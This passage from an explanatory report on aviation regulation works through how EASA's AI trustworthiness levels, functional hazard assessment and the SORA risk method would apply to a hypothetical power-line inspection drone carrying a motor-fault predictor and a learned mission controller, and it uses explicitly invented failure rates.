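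The designer can avoid the problem by giving the lost-link phase to conventional software. When the signal disappears, function B switches off and the pre-programmed return takes over. EASA excludes tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning, so version 2 can stay at level 2B. The lower level doesn't necessarily make the drone safer, because the pre-programmed return can't react to what is below and might land the drone on a road that function B's cameras would have recognised.

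Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as wanting humans to remain the "sole decision-making authority". The association also cautions against rules that people could interpret as giving AI operational authority. By EASA's definition, a Level 2B system already has some authority, so the association's position would rule out anything above 2A. EASA replies that at Level 2 the user keeps full oversight and remains accountable for the operation. It concedes that the transfer of authority at Level 3 will require specific thought about who is accountable.

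The association's principle makes sense in a cockpit with two pilots. It is harder to apply to a drone that has lost its link, because no human can direct it until contact returns. If the AI doesn't decide what the drone does, the realistic alternative is to follow a decision an engineer made months earlier, without knowing what would be under the drone.

### Connecting the predictor to a landing command

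Suppose an engineer adds a feature to function A that lands the drone automatically if the predicted chance of a motor failure in the next ten minutes exceeds 90%. The applicant then has to start again from the list of users. The users now include the remote pilot as well as the technician, because the pilot has to deal with a drone that descends on its own. The feature also adds a high-level task, responding to a motor fault in flight, and the system performs all four kinds of work.

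The same predictor moves from 1A to at least 2A, and its exact level depends on what the pilot can do about the landing. If the drone announces its decision and the pilot can check and cancel it before the descent, the system is probably 2A. If one pilot oversees many drones and can stop the landing only after an alert, it is 3A. If the landing also works with the link down, it may be 3B, the top of the scale.

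An applicant would have a weak case for arguing that the new feature doesn't count because it is a single line of conventional code that compares a number with a threshold. EASA's definition of an AI-based system includes conventional parts as well as those that learn, and here the learned output determines whether the drone lands, with no person involved between the prediction and the descent. Even if the point were arguable, the applicant would have to assume the higher level.

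If the mission controller acts on the fault predictor's warnings, there is also little reason to treat them as two systems. The predictor then takes on the controller's level and needs any extra evidence that level requires. A company that wants to keep the predictor's approval simple should send its output only to people.

### What the 2026 draft changes

The first issue of the Concept Paper, in December 2021, dealt only with Level 1. Issue 02 appeared on 6 March 2024, after a consultation in which 34 stakeholders sent about 900 comments, according to slides by EASA's AI programme manager, Soudain, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. Issue 02 lists Levels 3A and 3B but sets no objectives for applicants at those levels. It covers models that learn from labelled examples, offers initial guidance on models that learn from unlabelled data, and requires both kinds to be frozen at the time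 of approval. EASA doesn't regard Issue 02 as definitive guidance but may refer to it in individual certification projects.

EASA invited comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026 and describes it as the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The draft makes four changes that could affect the inspection drone.

The first, Level 0, covers AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct user contact and no link to decisions. During a trial, a company might run function A on every flight and store the predictions unread until the trial ends. Once a technician reads them before servicing the drone, function A is back at 1A. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, describes user contact as the only difference between Levels 0 and 1.

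The draft also offers guidance for Level 3. Judging by the blog post's summary, it largely keeps the split between 3A, where a person can step in after an alert, and 3B, where no human takes part. It adds ways to arrange oversight at these levels, including an independent system that monitors the AI on a person's behalf.

Reinforcement learning is the third addition. A developer could train function B in a simulator by rewarding it for reaching the next tower and penalising it for flying too close to other aircraft. Issue 02 doesn't cover a controller trained this way, although it might behave the same way in flight, and therefore hold the same authority, as one trained on examples.

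The fourth addition, symbolic AI, could bring in software that its developers have never thought of as AI. Symbolic AI solves problems by drawing inferences from a store of logic or knowledge. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, includes search and optimisation methods in this category. Many route planners use these methods to compare possible paths and select the best one that avoids every obstacle. A planner with no learned parts needs no AI level under Issue 02, but it might need one under the draft, depending on where EASA sets the boundary of symbolic AI. According to the blog post, the draft still separates symbolic AI from conventional programs in which people have written out every rule. A fixed return to the launch point should therefore stay outside the category, but a return that searches for its own route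 might fall within it.

Level 3B may not remain the top of the scale. Soudain's 2024 slides add a level for "autonomous AI", labelled "3C or 4" and followed by a question mark. EASA would work on it only if such systems are acceptable under the AI Act's article on human oversight.

Binding rules are further behind. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to comments on its proposed specifications, which stop at Level 2. Issue 02 and a proposed rule therefore cover versions 1 and 2 of function B, while the only detailed guidance for version 3 is a draft.

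### The level does not measure harm

A high level means that the AI has a lot of authority, but that authority can be harmless. A separate, unsupervised system that aims the drone's camera would probably be rated 3B, higher than a version of function B that steers the drone near a helicopter while a pilot watches. If the go/no-go recommender locked the motors after a "no-go" and nobody could override it, it would also be Level 3 on a literal reading, even though a drone locked on the ground poses almost no danger.

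The reverse case is more worrying. If technicians stop inspecting the motors and rely on Function A's warnings, the function stays at 1A because the technicians still have full authority.

EASA therefore judges criticality separately, giving each system an assurance level based on how severe the effects of a failure could be. The guidance adjusts its objectives to both the AI level and the assurance level. The two can differ widely, as the draft's treatment of large language models shows. As Ramos Silva and Burke report, their controller would rank near the top for authority, yet the draft would admit the language model inside it only if it contributes to no hazard worse than a slight degradation. An applicant who looked only at the AI level might put more work into the camera than into the motors.

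## Judging what a failure could do, and why control rates above diagnosis

An applicant sets the assurance level according to what each failure of the AI would do to the drone and to people, regardless of how much authority the AI has. Engineers determine this with a functional hazard assessment, a method aviation used long before anyone proposed machine learning for aircraft. They list the system's functions, identify how each could fail, grade the effect of each failure and decide how rare it must be. EASA requires failures with worse effects to be rarer, for AI as for any other system.

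The assessment considers functions before parts. Engineers first ask what would happen if the drone landed in the wrong place, and then whether a neural network, a cracked lens or a loose connector could cause that.

A function can fail by stopping with an alert, stopping unnoticed, acting when it shouldn't, or acting too late. It can also produce a wrong output that looks right. This failure matters most for learned functions, because a typical image classifier returns an answer for any picture it receives. Function B's landing-site finder might classify a snow-covered pond as a level field with 94% confidence, and nothing on the pilot's screen would distinguish that answer from a correct one.

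### Grading the effects

The conventional scale for large aeroplanes has five grades, each with a target for how often the failure may occur and a letter for the assurance level.

| Severity | Rough meaning on a large aeroplane | Target per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Below 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with a few people badly hurt or killed | Below 10⁻⁷ | B |
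| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, perhaps with injuries | Below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or some extra work for the crew | Below 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E |

This scale assumes people on board. A drone carries nobody, so engineers grade what happens to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and the loss of the drone may count for little. Ignoring air resistance, a 10 kg drone that falls 60 m hits the ground with nearly 6,000 joules, far more than it takes to kill someone, but it harms nobody if the area below is empty. Taylor (2026), in *New Publication*, describes a report from EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, that identifies where the standard methods may need tailoring for new designs and uses.

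Because so much depends on the surroundings, EASA wants applicants to do the assessment in the context of the concept of operations. For a power line that crosses farmland and one busy road, the grades might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|
| Function A gives no reading | The technician sees a blank field and inspects the motor | No safety effect |
| Function A reports a fault in a sound motor | The technician replaces a good motor | No safety effect |
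| Function A passes a worn motor, and the technician inspects it anyway | The inspection usually finds the wear | Minor |
| Function A passes a worn motor, and nobody inspects it | The motor stops in flight and the drone falls, possibly onto the road | Hazardous |
| Function B shuts down and reports it | The pre-programmed return takes over | Minor or major |
| Function B mistakes a pond for a field | The operator loses the drone, with nobody nearby | Minor or major |
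| Function B mistakes the road for a field | The drone descends in front of a car | Hazardous |
| Function B turns towards a helicopter | The two aircraft collide | Catastrophic |

The third and fourth rows describe the same software making the same mistake. The grade is two steps higher in the fourth row only because the technician's routine differs.

An applicant can dispute individual grades. A drone that comes down on the road might kill a whole family in a car, which would justify "catastrophic", or it might land in a gap in the traffic. Safety engineers usually grade the worst effect that could credibly occur, so an applicant who claims a lower grade has to explain what would prevent the worse one. "The road is usually quiet" is a weak explanation. A much stronger one is that the drone never flies within 100 m of the road and a separate system enforces that limit.

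### From a grade to an assurance level

For a hardware part, an engineer can compare the target directly with a failure rate. If a motor controller burns out once in a million hours, its rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. Conventional software doesn't wear out, but it may contain errors. EASA notes that aviation engineers don't put a number on its reliability. Instead, they use the severity grade to decide how rigorously to develop and check it. Recognised development methods then give enough confidence that no remaining error will cause a failure. In the probability calculation, engineers normally count only the reliability of the software's inputs and of the hardware that runs it.

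Machine learning doesn't fit this division neatly, because a trained model makes some mistakes even when its developers have done everything right, and they can measure how often. EASA therefore wants an applicant both to assign an assurance level and to choose performance measures that yield an observed probability for each failure that matters to safety.

Those measures need careful conversion to rates per flight hour. If the landing-site finder misjudges one photograph in 10,000, its failure rate isn't 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, because it may examine hundreds of photographs before one landing. The errors also cluster. If the finder misjudges a pond in one frame, it will probably misjudge it in the next fifty, so averaging the frames won't help.

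In its list of steps for AI, EASA also asks the applicant to work out what happens when the system receives data from outside its operational domain, and to identify the sources of uncertainty and reduce their effects. *CoDANN II*, EASA's joint report with the company Daedalean on a neural network that detects other aircraft by camera, covers unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty estimation in separate sections of its safety assessment. Some models can estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs, and a monitoring function can use that estimate to reject an output. This helps with blurred images, but it may not help with the pond if the model gives a wrong answer with low estimated uncertainty.

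The overall standard is equivalence with traditional systems. EASA's guidance is meant to show that a system with AI poses no more risk to people, personal property or critical infrastructure than one without it. Infrastructure matters too for a power-line drone, because a fall onto the line could cut power to a town without hurting anyone.

In the example, function B, the mission controller, belongs at level A because of its worst effect. Function A, the diagnostic tool, belongs at level D if the motor inspections are in place, but rises to level B, one step below the mission controller, if they are not. The usual ranking of control above diagnosis therefore depends on conditions that an applicant has to establish.

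### Why control usually rates higher

The most obvious reason control rates above diagnosis is that a controller's output moves the aircraft. In one certification project, Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, developed a small neural network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to airline pilots. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the function received level D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot is always involved. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial.

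Severity depends on what the output moves and what is nearby, so direct action alone doesn't raise the grade, as the camera-aiming function shows.

Control also tends to leave less time for correction than diagnosis does, but there are exceptions. Function B might plan tomorrow's route this afternoon, giving the pilot all evening to check it against a map. A diagnostic warning that a motor will stop within a minute leaves less time than most route changes do. An applicant should therefore state the time available for each decision, since it can't be inferred from the labels "control" and "diagnosis".

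Checks on a controller are also less independent than checks on a diagnostic tool. A technician can take the motor off the drone, spin it by hand and measure the play in the bearing, all without relying on function A. A remote pilot checking function B relies mostly on positions and pictures sent by the drone. If the drone's position is wrong by 80 m, the pilot's map has the same error, and the planned turn looks sensible on it. A ground radar would give the pilot an independent position reading, but many inspection flights won't have one.

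Losing the radio link removes even that check, possibly when it is most needed, since a storm that blocks the signal may also push the drone off course and force a landing. Function A doesn't need the link during the flight, because the drone can store its readings for the technician to read that evening.

Finally, every drone with the same frozen model will make the same mistake. Engineers often guard against hardware failures by installing two of the same part. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Two copies of the same landing-site finder give no such protection, since both will misjudge the same pond. Aviation engineers already treat development errors as a possible common cause of several failures. They run dedicated analyses to find such causes and design the system so that one error can't defeat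 every safeguard.

This last reason applies to diagnosis as much as to control. If function A was never trained on a certain kind of bearing wear, it will miss that wear on all 100 drones in a fleet. But the bearings will wear out on different days over several months, so the operator can ground the rest after the second or third failure. A first snowfall, by contrast, reaches every drone in the region on the same morning, and a controller that can't recognise snow may land several of them badly before anyone notices a pattern.

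### A worked example with invented numbers

A short calculation with invented inputs shows how much the surrounding checks matter. Motor faults begin at a rate of one per 1,000 flight hours. A technician's manual check misses 10% of them, and function A misses 20%. Function B makes dangerous errors, also at a rate of one per 1,000 flight hours, and a supervisor catches 90% of those errors while the link works.

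| Arrangement | Calculation | Rate per flight hour | Events in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check only | 10⁻³ × 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| Function A added to the manual check | 10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| Function A instead of the manual check | 10⁻³ × 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 |
| Function B with a supervisor | 10⁻³ × 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| Function B with the link down | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 100 |

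A fleet of 100 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would fly 100,000 hours annually. Adding the predictor to the manual check cuts missed motor faults from ten to two, but replacing the check with the predictor raises them from ten to twenty. The software is the same in both cases, so a vendor can't say whether it makes drones safer without knowing how the customer will use it.

The figure of two is optimistic because it assumes that the misses are independent, so that function A still misses only 20% of the faults the technician overlooks. But some faults are hard to detect by either method. A hairline crack that the technician can't see may also produce almost no vibration. If function A misses half of the faults the technician misses, the figure rises to five a year. If it misses all of them, the figure is ten, the same as without the software.

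Technicians may also check less carefully once they have the software. EASA warns that people can trust an AI system too much or too little. The technician's miss rate could rise from 10% to 50% before the benefit of function A disappeared, since 0.5 × 0.2 is 0.1, the miss rate of the manual check alone. Above 50%, the fleet is worse off with two checks than it was with one. If technicians stop looking altogether, function A would have to miss no more than 10% of faults to match the old routine.

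For function B, the table's last two rows describe different moments of the same flight. If the link is down for 2% of flying time, the average rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, barely above the figure for a perfect link. An applicant who reports only this average hides the most dangerous part of the operation, because emergencies often coincide with a lost link. Suppose function B makes dangerous errors ten times as often when the link is down, because it has to choose landing sites in bad weather. The average then rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and two-thirds of the uncorrected errors occur in that 2% of flying time.

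The table gives the same rate, 10⁻⁴, for a manual motor check and for a supervised controller, but the two rates measure different events. A missed bearing fault may cause no trouble for another thirty hours, until the next inspection finds it. If only one missed fault in ten stops a motor in flight, the manual check alone allows one in-flight failure in 100,000 hours. Function B's ten errors are dangerous movements that have already begun and that nobody has corrected. Some will end harmlessly, for example because the road was empty, but no later inspection can catch them.

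If function B's errors are hazardous, the target is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the supervised controller misses it by a factor of 1,000. To meet the target through supervision alone, the supervisor would have to catch 99.99% of the errors, which nobody could reasonably promise. If the supervisor still catches 90%, function B must err no more than once in a million hours. With the link down, it must meet the whole target of one in ten million by itself. Since better supervision can't achieve this, the improvement has to come mainly from the controller or from another automatic safeguard on board.

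### When a diagnostic tool needs qualification

A diagnostic tool can therefore keep its low rating only while something else independently checks its output. This matches EASA's 2026 test, under which tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". EASA wants each branch of aviation to apply this test in its own way.

"Fully" is the harder requirement to meet. To verify function A's output fully, technicians must inspect the motors it passes as healthy as well as those it flags, because a missed fault can bring a drone down. If they inspect only the flagged motors, the maintenance records may look excellent, perhaps with 95% of alarms confirmed, but nobody will have checked for missed faults. Inspecting one in ten of the passed motors would help the company estimate how often function A misses a fault, but the other nine would still fly without anyone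 checking the software's result.

Whether an inspection is independent depends on how the technician works. A technician who sees function A's verdict of "healthy, 98%" before inspecting may look less carefully. The company can reduce this effect by having the technician record a finding before seeing the prediction. An automatic check isn't independent either if it uses the same vibration sensor as function A, because a loose sensor would give both bad data.

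Many companies would buy a fault predictor to avoid routine inspections, but full verification under these conditions means keeping them. The predictor can still be worth having because it can catch a bearing that deteriorates between inspections. A company that wants to save on inspections, however, should expect to qualify the tool and include that cost when deciding whether to buy.

EASA's proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07, also exclude AI verification tools that lack independent human checks, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone regulation blog. Under these specifications, a company therefore couldn't rely on a second AI alone to check the first.

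Applicants have less guidance on grading a maintenance tool than on grading equipment on the aircraft. EASA's 2024 guidance sets out a full safety assessment for airborne systems but lists maintenance among the fields that have no guidance yet on an initial assessment. EASA plans to develop an AI-specific risk assessment for those fields as part of its rulemaking on AI. Until then, it says a maintenance organisation should qualify and calibrate any new equipment. The meaning of calibration is less obvious for function A than for a torque wrench. It might mean checking each year that about 70% of the motors with a predicted 70% chance of failure do fail, which is hard to check when technicians replace most of them first.

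### EASA's limit on critical functions

Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will not yet accept an application, whatever the evidence, if any machine-learning part needs assurance level A or B, the levels for the most critical functions. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D for now. EASA says this is because nobody has much operational experience with the guidance, and because it doesn't yet have accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

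Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace, give an example of why the old methods fall short. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, and they look into any code the tests missed. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100% and still give almost no information about whether the network will recognise a pond.

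Function B, as graded above, exceeds the limit because a turn towards a helicopter could be catastrophic. Function A would exceed it too if it ran on the drone as the only protection against a motor failure over the road. It would then need level B, and EASA would refuse it along with the mission controller. The limit depends on the harm a failure could do, even for systems that only give information.

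In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level because an independent part would catch its errors. EASA doesn't allow this within a machine-learning component, so the applicant can't avoid the limit by pointing to a backup there. EASA does allow different levels for different components in the safety analysis, so a developer can separate the landing-site finder from the traffic-avoidance model and rate each by its own worst failure. The highest AI level, by contrast, applies to the whole system.

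The more practical approach is to limit what the learned part can do. If function B can change the route only within a 50 m corridor along the line, and conventional software keeps the drone inside it, many of the worst failures are no longer possible. The developer must then show that the corridor is safe and that the conventional software, rather than the learned part, can be relied on to keep the drone there.

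It's unclear how much of the limit remains in EASA's later texts. Halldale quotes the agency as saying that NPA 2025-07 limits how critical AI systems may be "initially", so some restriction remains. According to the blog 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, sorts hazards into five classes from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact), and assigns assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. If AL2 matches the old level B, EASA would now consider functions whose failure is hazardous but not catastrophic, which it refused to do in 2024. The blog doesn't explain how the new levels correspond to the old letters, so an applicant would need to confirm this reading with EASA before relying on it.

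Proposed Issue 03 strictly limits ready-made models such as large language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* doesn't say whether EASA still refuses levels A and B for machine learning in general. Until the agency publishes a final version, a cautious developer should plan as if the 2024 limit still applied.

### Safety gains that caution forgoes

Refusing an AI function may also lead to deaths in accidents that the function would have prevented. EASA acknowledges in its September 2026 paper that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods couldn't achieve. Landing-site selection is a plausible example. A camera system that is right 99 times out of 100 might prevent far more injuries than it caused if it replaced a pre-programmed landing.

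A hazard assessment can miss this because it covers only what happens when a function fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drones without automatic avoidance come dangerously close to other aircraft ten times in 100,000 flight hours. Function B prevents eight of these encounters and causes one new one, so the total drops from ten to three. The conventional assessment rates the new encounter as severe but leaves out the eight that Function B prevents.

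Approval of function B could be delayed until 2035 or later. In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and every version of function B is at one of these levels or higher. Lower-level systems may be approved sooner. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal EASA approvals of AI by the end of 2025.

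Issue 03 contains a partial answer called "net safety benefit". As *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes it, an applicant who demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's assurance level lowered by one. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a fixed minimum level.

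These limits may exclude the functions with the strongest case for a reduction. Traffic avoidance prevents mid-air collisions, but a bad avoidance turn can cause one, so its worst failure is catastrophic and it probably wouldn't qualify. Function A with inspections in place is already at level D and may not be able to go any lower. The landing-site finder is a better candidate if the developer can show that its worst failure is hazardous rather than catastrophic. A reduction from B to C could bring the finder within the 2024 limit, if EASA lets applicants use the credit that way.

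Pilots may object to any such reduction in assurance work. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that authorities must certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system, and that the label "AI" doesn't make a lower level of control or understanding acceptable. The association was commenting on NPA 2025-07, not on the credit, but its principle is an argument against the credit too. EASA also says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The credit is compatible with that position only if the expected number of accidents stays the same or falls when the developer does less assurance work.

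That is hard to establish, partly because the argument can become circular. The claim that function B prevents eight encounters rests on evidence of how well the function performs. If the board lowers the assurance level to credit that benefit, it accepts less rigorous evidence, which weakens the case for giving the credit. The board could avoid this by requiring strong proof of the benefit first and reducing only the remaining work.

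The benefits and the risks may also fall on different people. Automatic avoidance protects helicopter crews, who chose to fly. If it makes more drones descend quickly, the people underneath bear the added risk, and they gain nothing from the inspection flight except perhaps a more reliable electricity supply. A fall in the total from ten to three would not show that the risk had shifted to them.

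The draft also lets developers collect data through "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights without controlling anything. Function B could record the turns it would have made while a person or conventional software flew the drone. After 100,000 hours, its developer could count the close encounters it detected and the unnecessary turns it would have made. The records couldn't show how a helicopter pilot would have reacted to those turns, because the drone never made them.

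## Rating the whole operation with SORA in the EU and the UK

A regulator has to approve the system and also the operation, which is a particular company flying a particular drone over a particular place. In the EU and the UK, regulators rate the operation with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which produces a grade from I to VI called the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL). The grade depends on the drone's size and speed, the number of people below and the chance of meeting other aircraft. It does not depend on how much authority the AI has, so a drone with function B gets the same SAIL as one with only function A.

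JARUS, the international group of drone regulators, published the current version of SORA in *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). The EU adopted it in September 2025 through EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA applies to the "specific" category, which lies between the low-risk "open" category and the highest-risk "certified" category. It aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground and, in mostly uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours. At these rates, drones should pose no greater risk to third parties than crewed aviation does.

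### The ten steps

The operator:

1. describes the operation, including the route, the drone and the procedures;
2. finds the initial ground risk class, from 1 to 10, using the drone's size, its maximum speed and the population density below;
3. subtracts points for measures that protect people on the ground, such as a parachute;
4. finds the initial air risk class, from a (crewed aircraft almost never appear) to d (they appear often);
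5. lowers that class, if possible, by restricting where or when the drone flies;
6. reads off how good the detect and avoid function must be;
7. combines the ground and air risk classes into the SAIL;
8. finds how reliably the drone must stay inside its permitted area, which SORA calls containment;
9. looks up how strictly the SAIL applies each of 17 safety objectives;
10. assembles the evidence for the authority.

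EASA advises operators to agree the results of the first nine steps with the authority before they collect the evidence. Otherwise, a mistake in the population density figure could waste months of testing.

SORA grades each safety objective as low, medium or high in "robustness". The grade depends on how well a measure reduces the risk and how convincingly the applicant proves it, whichever is weaker. An excellent geofence supported only by a declaration therefore counts as low. In general, applicants declare compliance for a low grade. For medium, they also submit evidence, unless they used a method that EASA has published. For high, the authority or a body it appoints verifies the claim.

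### How often the operator may lose control

Each SAIL corresponds to a maximum rate at which the operator may lose control of the operation. Loss of control covers any situation that no contingency procedure can handle, or whose outcome depends largely on luck. It includes a drone leaving its permitted area or making an unplanned emergency shutdown inside that area, but not a planned diversion to a safe landing site.

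| SAIL | Losses of control per flight hour | Losses in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10⁻¹ (extrapolated) | 10,000 |
| II | 10⁻² (extrapolated) | 1,000 |
| III | 10⁻³ (implied) | 100 |
| IV | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| V | 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| VI | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |

EASA states the rates for SAIL IV to VI. For SAIL III, it puts the total at 10⁻⁴ and remarks that technical faults traditionally cause about 10% of the total, and the rate follows from these two figures. A respondent to an EASA consultation reached the same figure by expecting about 1,000 losses of control for each death at SAIL III. The rates for SAIL I and II are extrapolated from the higher levels.

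These allowances are looser than the hazard targets for large aeroplanes because, at the lower levels, SORA relies on few people being below, but they can still be hard to meet. In the invented figures used earlier for the hazard assessment, function B under supervision made uncorrected dangerous errors at 10⁻⁴ per hour. If each error led to a loss of control, function B would use up the whole technical allowance at SAIL III and leave nothing for the motors, the battery or the radio. At SAIL IV, the same 10% share would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, and function B's error rate would be ten times the allowance.

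### The same drone over farmland and over a suburb

The inspection drone measures 2 m across and has a top speed of 20 m/s, so it falls in SORA's column for drones up to 3 m and 35 m/s. The operator must count the people under the planned route and in a strip on each side, where the drone might come down if something goes wrong.

EASA's sample formulas give the width of that strip. For a drone flying at a height of 60 m, position and map errors account for 7 m, a one-second reaction for 20 m and braking for another 20 m, which makes 47 m. A buffer for a falling drone adds 96 m, roughly the greatest height the drone could reach. The strip is then about 144 m wide on each side. With the five-second delay of a slow link and a supervisor who needs time to react, it grows to about 280 m. An automatic boundary function that reacts in a tenth of a second reduces it to about 113 m, which may be enough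 to exclude a row of houses.

Both flights in the table take place below 500 ft (about 150 m) in uncontrolled airspace, away from airports:

| Step | Farmland | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| People per km² | Under 50 | Under 5,000 |
| Initial ground risk class | 4 | 6 |
| Credit for people under roofs | None | −1 |
| Final ground risk class | 4 | 5 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Detect and avoid requirement | Low | Medium |
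| SAIL | III | IV |
| Containment | Low | Low |

The operator can claim the credit over the suburb because a 10 kg drone shouldn't break through an ordinary roof, and people spend on average no more than about 10% of their time outdoors. Anyone in open fields is probably working outside, so the operator can't reasonably claim the credit there. Without the credit, the suburb's ground risk class would be 6 and its SAIL would be V.

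The densest part of the strip sets the initial ground risk class. If the farmland route passes a village with 300 people per km², the class rises to 5 and the SAIL to IV, even if the rest of the route is empty. The operator can move the route, claim the roof credit for the village if it qualifies, or assess that stretch separately.

A parachute that cuts the risk to people by 90% lowers the ground risk class by another point. Over farmland, this reduces the SAIL from III to II. In the suburb, the ground risk class falls to 4, but the SAIL stays at IV because that is the minimum for air risk class c. To reach SAIL III, the operator would also have to reduce the air risk.

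### What changes in the evidence

Moving from SAIL III to SAIL IV makes ten of the 17 safety objectives stricter, but the larger change is who checks the drone's design. At SAIL I to III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone complies. At SAIL IV, EASA examines the design and issues a design verification report. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, the kind of approval an airliner has. Because of the roof credit, the designer of the suburban drone doesn't need a type certificate.

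The national authority also checks the operator more closely at higher SAILs. At SAIL III, it audits the company before its first flight. At SAIL IV, the company must hold an operator certificate, and the authority verifies its competence.

To meet the system safety objective, the designer of the farmland drone carries out a functional hazard assessment, explains how the design limits the effects of probable failures, and declares that it meets EASA's published method. The designer of the suburban drone also needs a strategy for detecting, announcing and managing any failure or combination of failures that would create a hazard. At SAIL V and VI only, EASA adds the conventional limits on how often severe failures may occur. At these levels, it also requires a recognised development standard for software whose errors could contribute to hazardous or catastrophic failures.

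This leaves a gap for function B. Its worst failure is catastrophic over farmland too, and EASA would refuse an application for it under the agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning. But at SAIL III the application doesn't have to go to EASA. A national authority could accept the designer's declaration, although it may ask for more evidence and would be wise to do so here.

The same difference affects function B's status under the AI Act. Function B is probably high-risk at SAIL IV, where EASA must verify the design, but on a plain reading it is not high-risk at SAIL III.

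### Where automation enters

Several of SORA's requirements concern work that AI could do. The table gives the grade for each at the two sites and shows where functions A and B would appear.

| Requirement | Farmland | Suburb | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Medium | Medium | A |
| System safety and reliability | Low | Medium | B, and A if it detects faults in flight |
| External services | Medium | High | Either, if it runs on another company's server |
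| Automatic protection of the flight envelope | Low | Medium | B |
| Safe recovery from human error | Low | Medium | B |
| Human-machine interface | Low | Medium | B's display to the pilot |
| Detect and avoid | Low | Medium | B |
| Containment | Low | Low | Preferably neither |

From SAIL III upwards, the maintenance objective helps justify function A's low rating, because the operator must schedule maintenance and inspections under a programme that follows the designer's requirements. A company that wants to drop the motor inspections and rely on function A's warnings would have to change that programme, and the designer would have to agree if it had specified the inspections. At SAIL I and II, the operator needs maintenance instructions, competent staff and records, but SORA doesn't require a scheduled programme. Function A can therefore replace inspections most easily at these two levels,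 where authorities also examine operations least.

Function A could also have a larger role in the suburb if the designer names it as the way to detect a failing motor in flight, because it then becomes part of the failure strategy that EASA reviews.

"Flight envelope" means the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres that the drone can safely perform. Protecting it from human error might mean refusing a pilot's command to climb too steeply. Conventional software can do this with fixed limits. If function B does it, the AI can overrule the pilot, which is also relevant to its AI level.

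SORA divides detect and avoid into detecting, deciding, commanding, executing and a feedback loop that checks the result. Function B covers all five when it avoids traffic on its own. At the low grade and below 500 ft, EASA expects most avoidance manoeuvres to be a rapid descent to a height where crewed aircraft never fly. This is much simpler than planning a turn around a helicopter, and conventional software could handle it, though the descent has to avoid the power line and anyone underneath. The operator can instead post observers along the route to watch the sky and warn the pilot, which removes the technical requirement but also much of the saving from flying beyond visual line of sight.

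For containment, the designer should use a geofence that is separate from the learned controller and stops the flight, because the controller may be causing the drone to leave its area.

Containment requirements can become stricter as the SAIL falls. For a drone of this size beside a city with up to 50,000 people per km², SAIL III requires low containment and SAIL II requires medium. The requirement is stricter at SAIL II because the operator has proved less about the drone's reliability.

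Automation can also lower the SAIL itself. SORA subtracts a point from the ground risk class if the crew or the system watches most of the ground below, detects people and steers the drone away from them. Function B's cameras might do this. On the farmland route, the class would then fall from 4 to 3 and the SAIL from III to II. At SAIL II, SORA no longer requires the operator to show compliance with the objective on system safety, so using function B to lower the SAIL would remove a check on function B itself. EASA lets each authority decide whether to accept technical equipment for this purpose and what proof to require. An authority that grants the point should ask for strong proof that the cameras detect people reliably.

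### One controller, four sets of demands

The SORA rating depends on the aircraft and where it flies, while the AI level depends on how much authority the AI has. Function B in the grid is the version that reroutes the drone by itself under a pilot's supervision, which is Level 2B. The test range has closed ground below and reserved airspace above, while the city has up to 50,000 people per km².

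| Place | SAIL with function A only (1A) | SAIL with function B (2B) | Who assesses the design in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | I | I | The national authority may accept the designer's statement |
| Farmland | III | III | The national authority may accept the designer's statement |
| Suburb | IV | IV | EASA, through a design verification report |
| City | V | V | EASA, through a type certificate |

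The two SAIL columns are identical. The same controller can fly on a declaration in one place and need a type certificate in another, with no change to its code or authority. A simple drone with no AI would also need a type certificate over the city.

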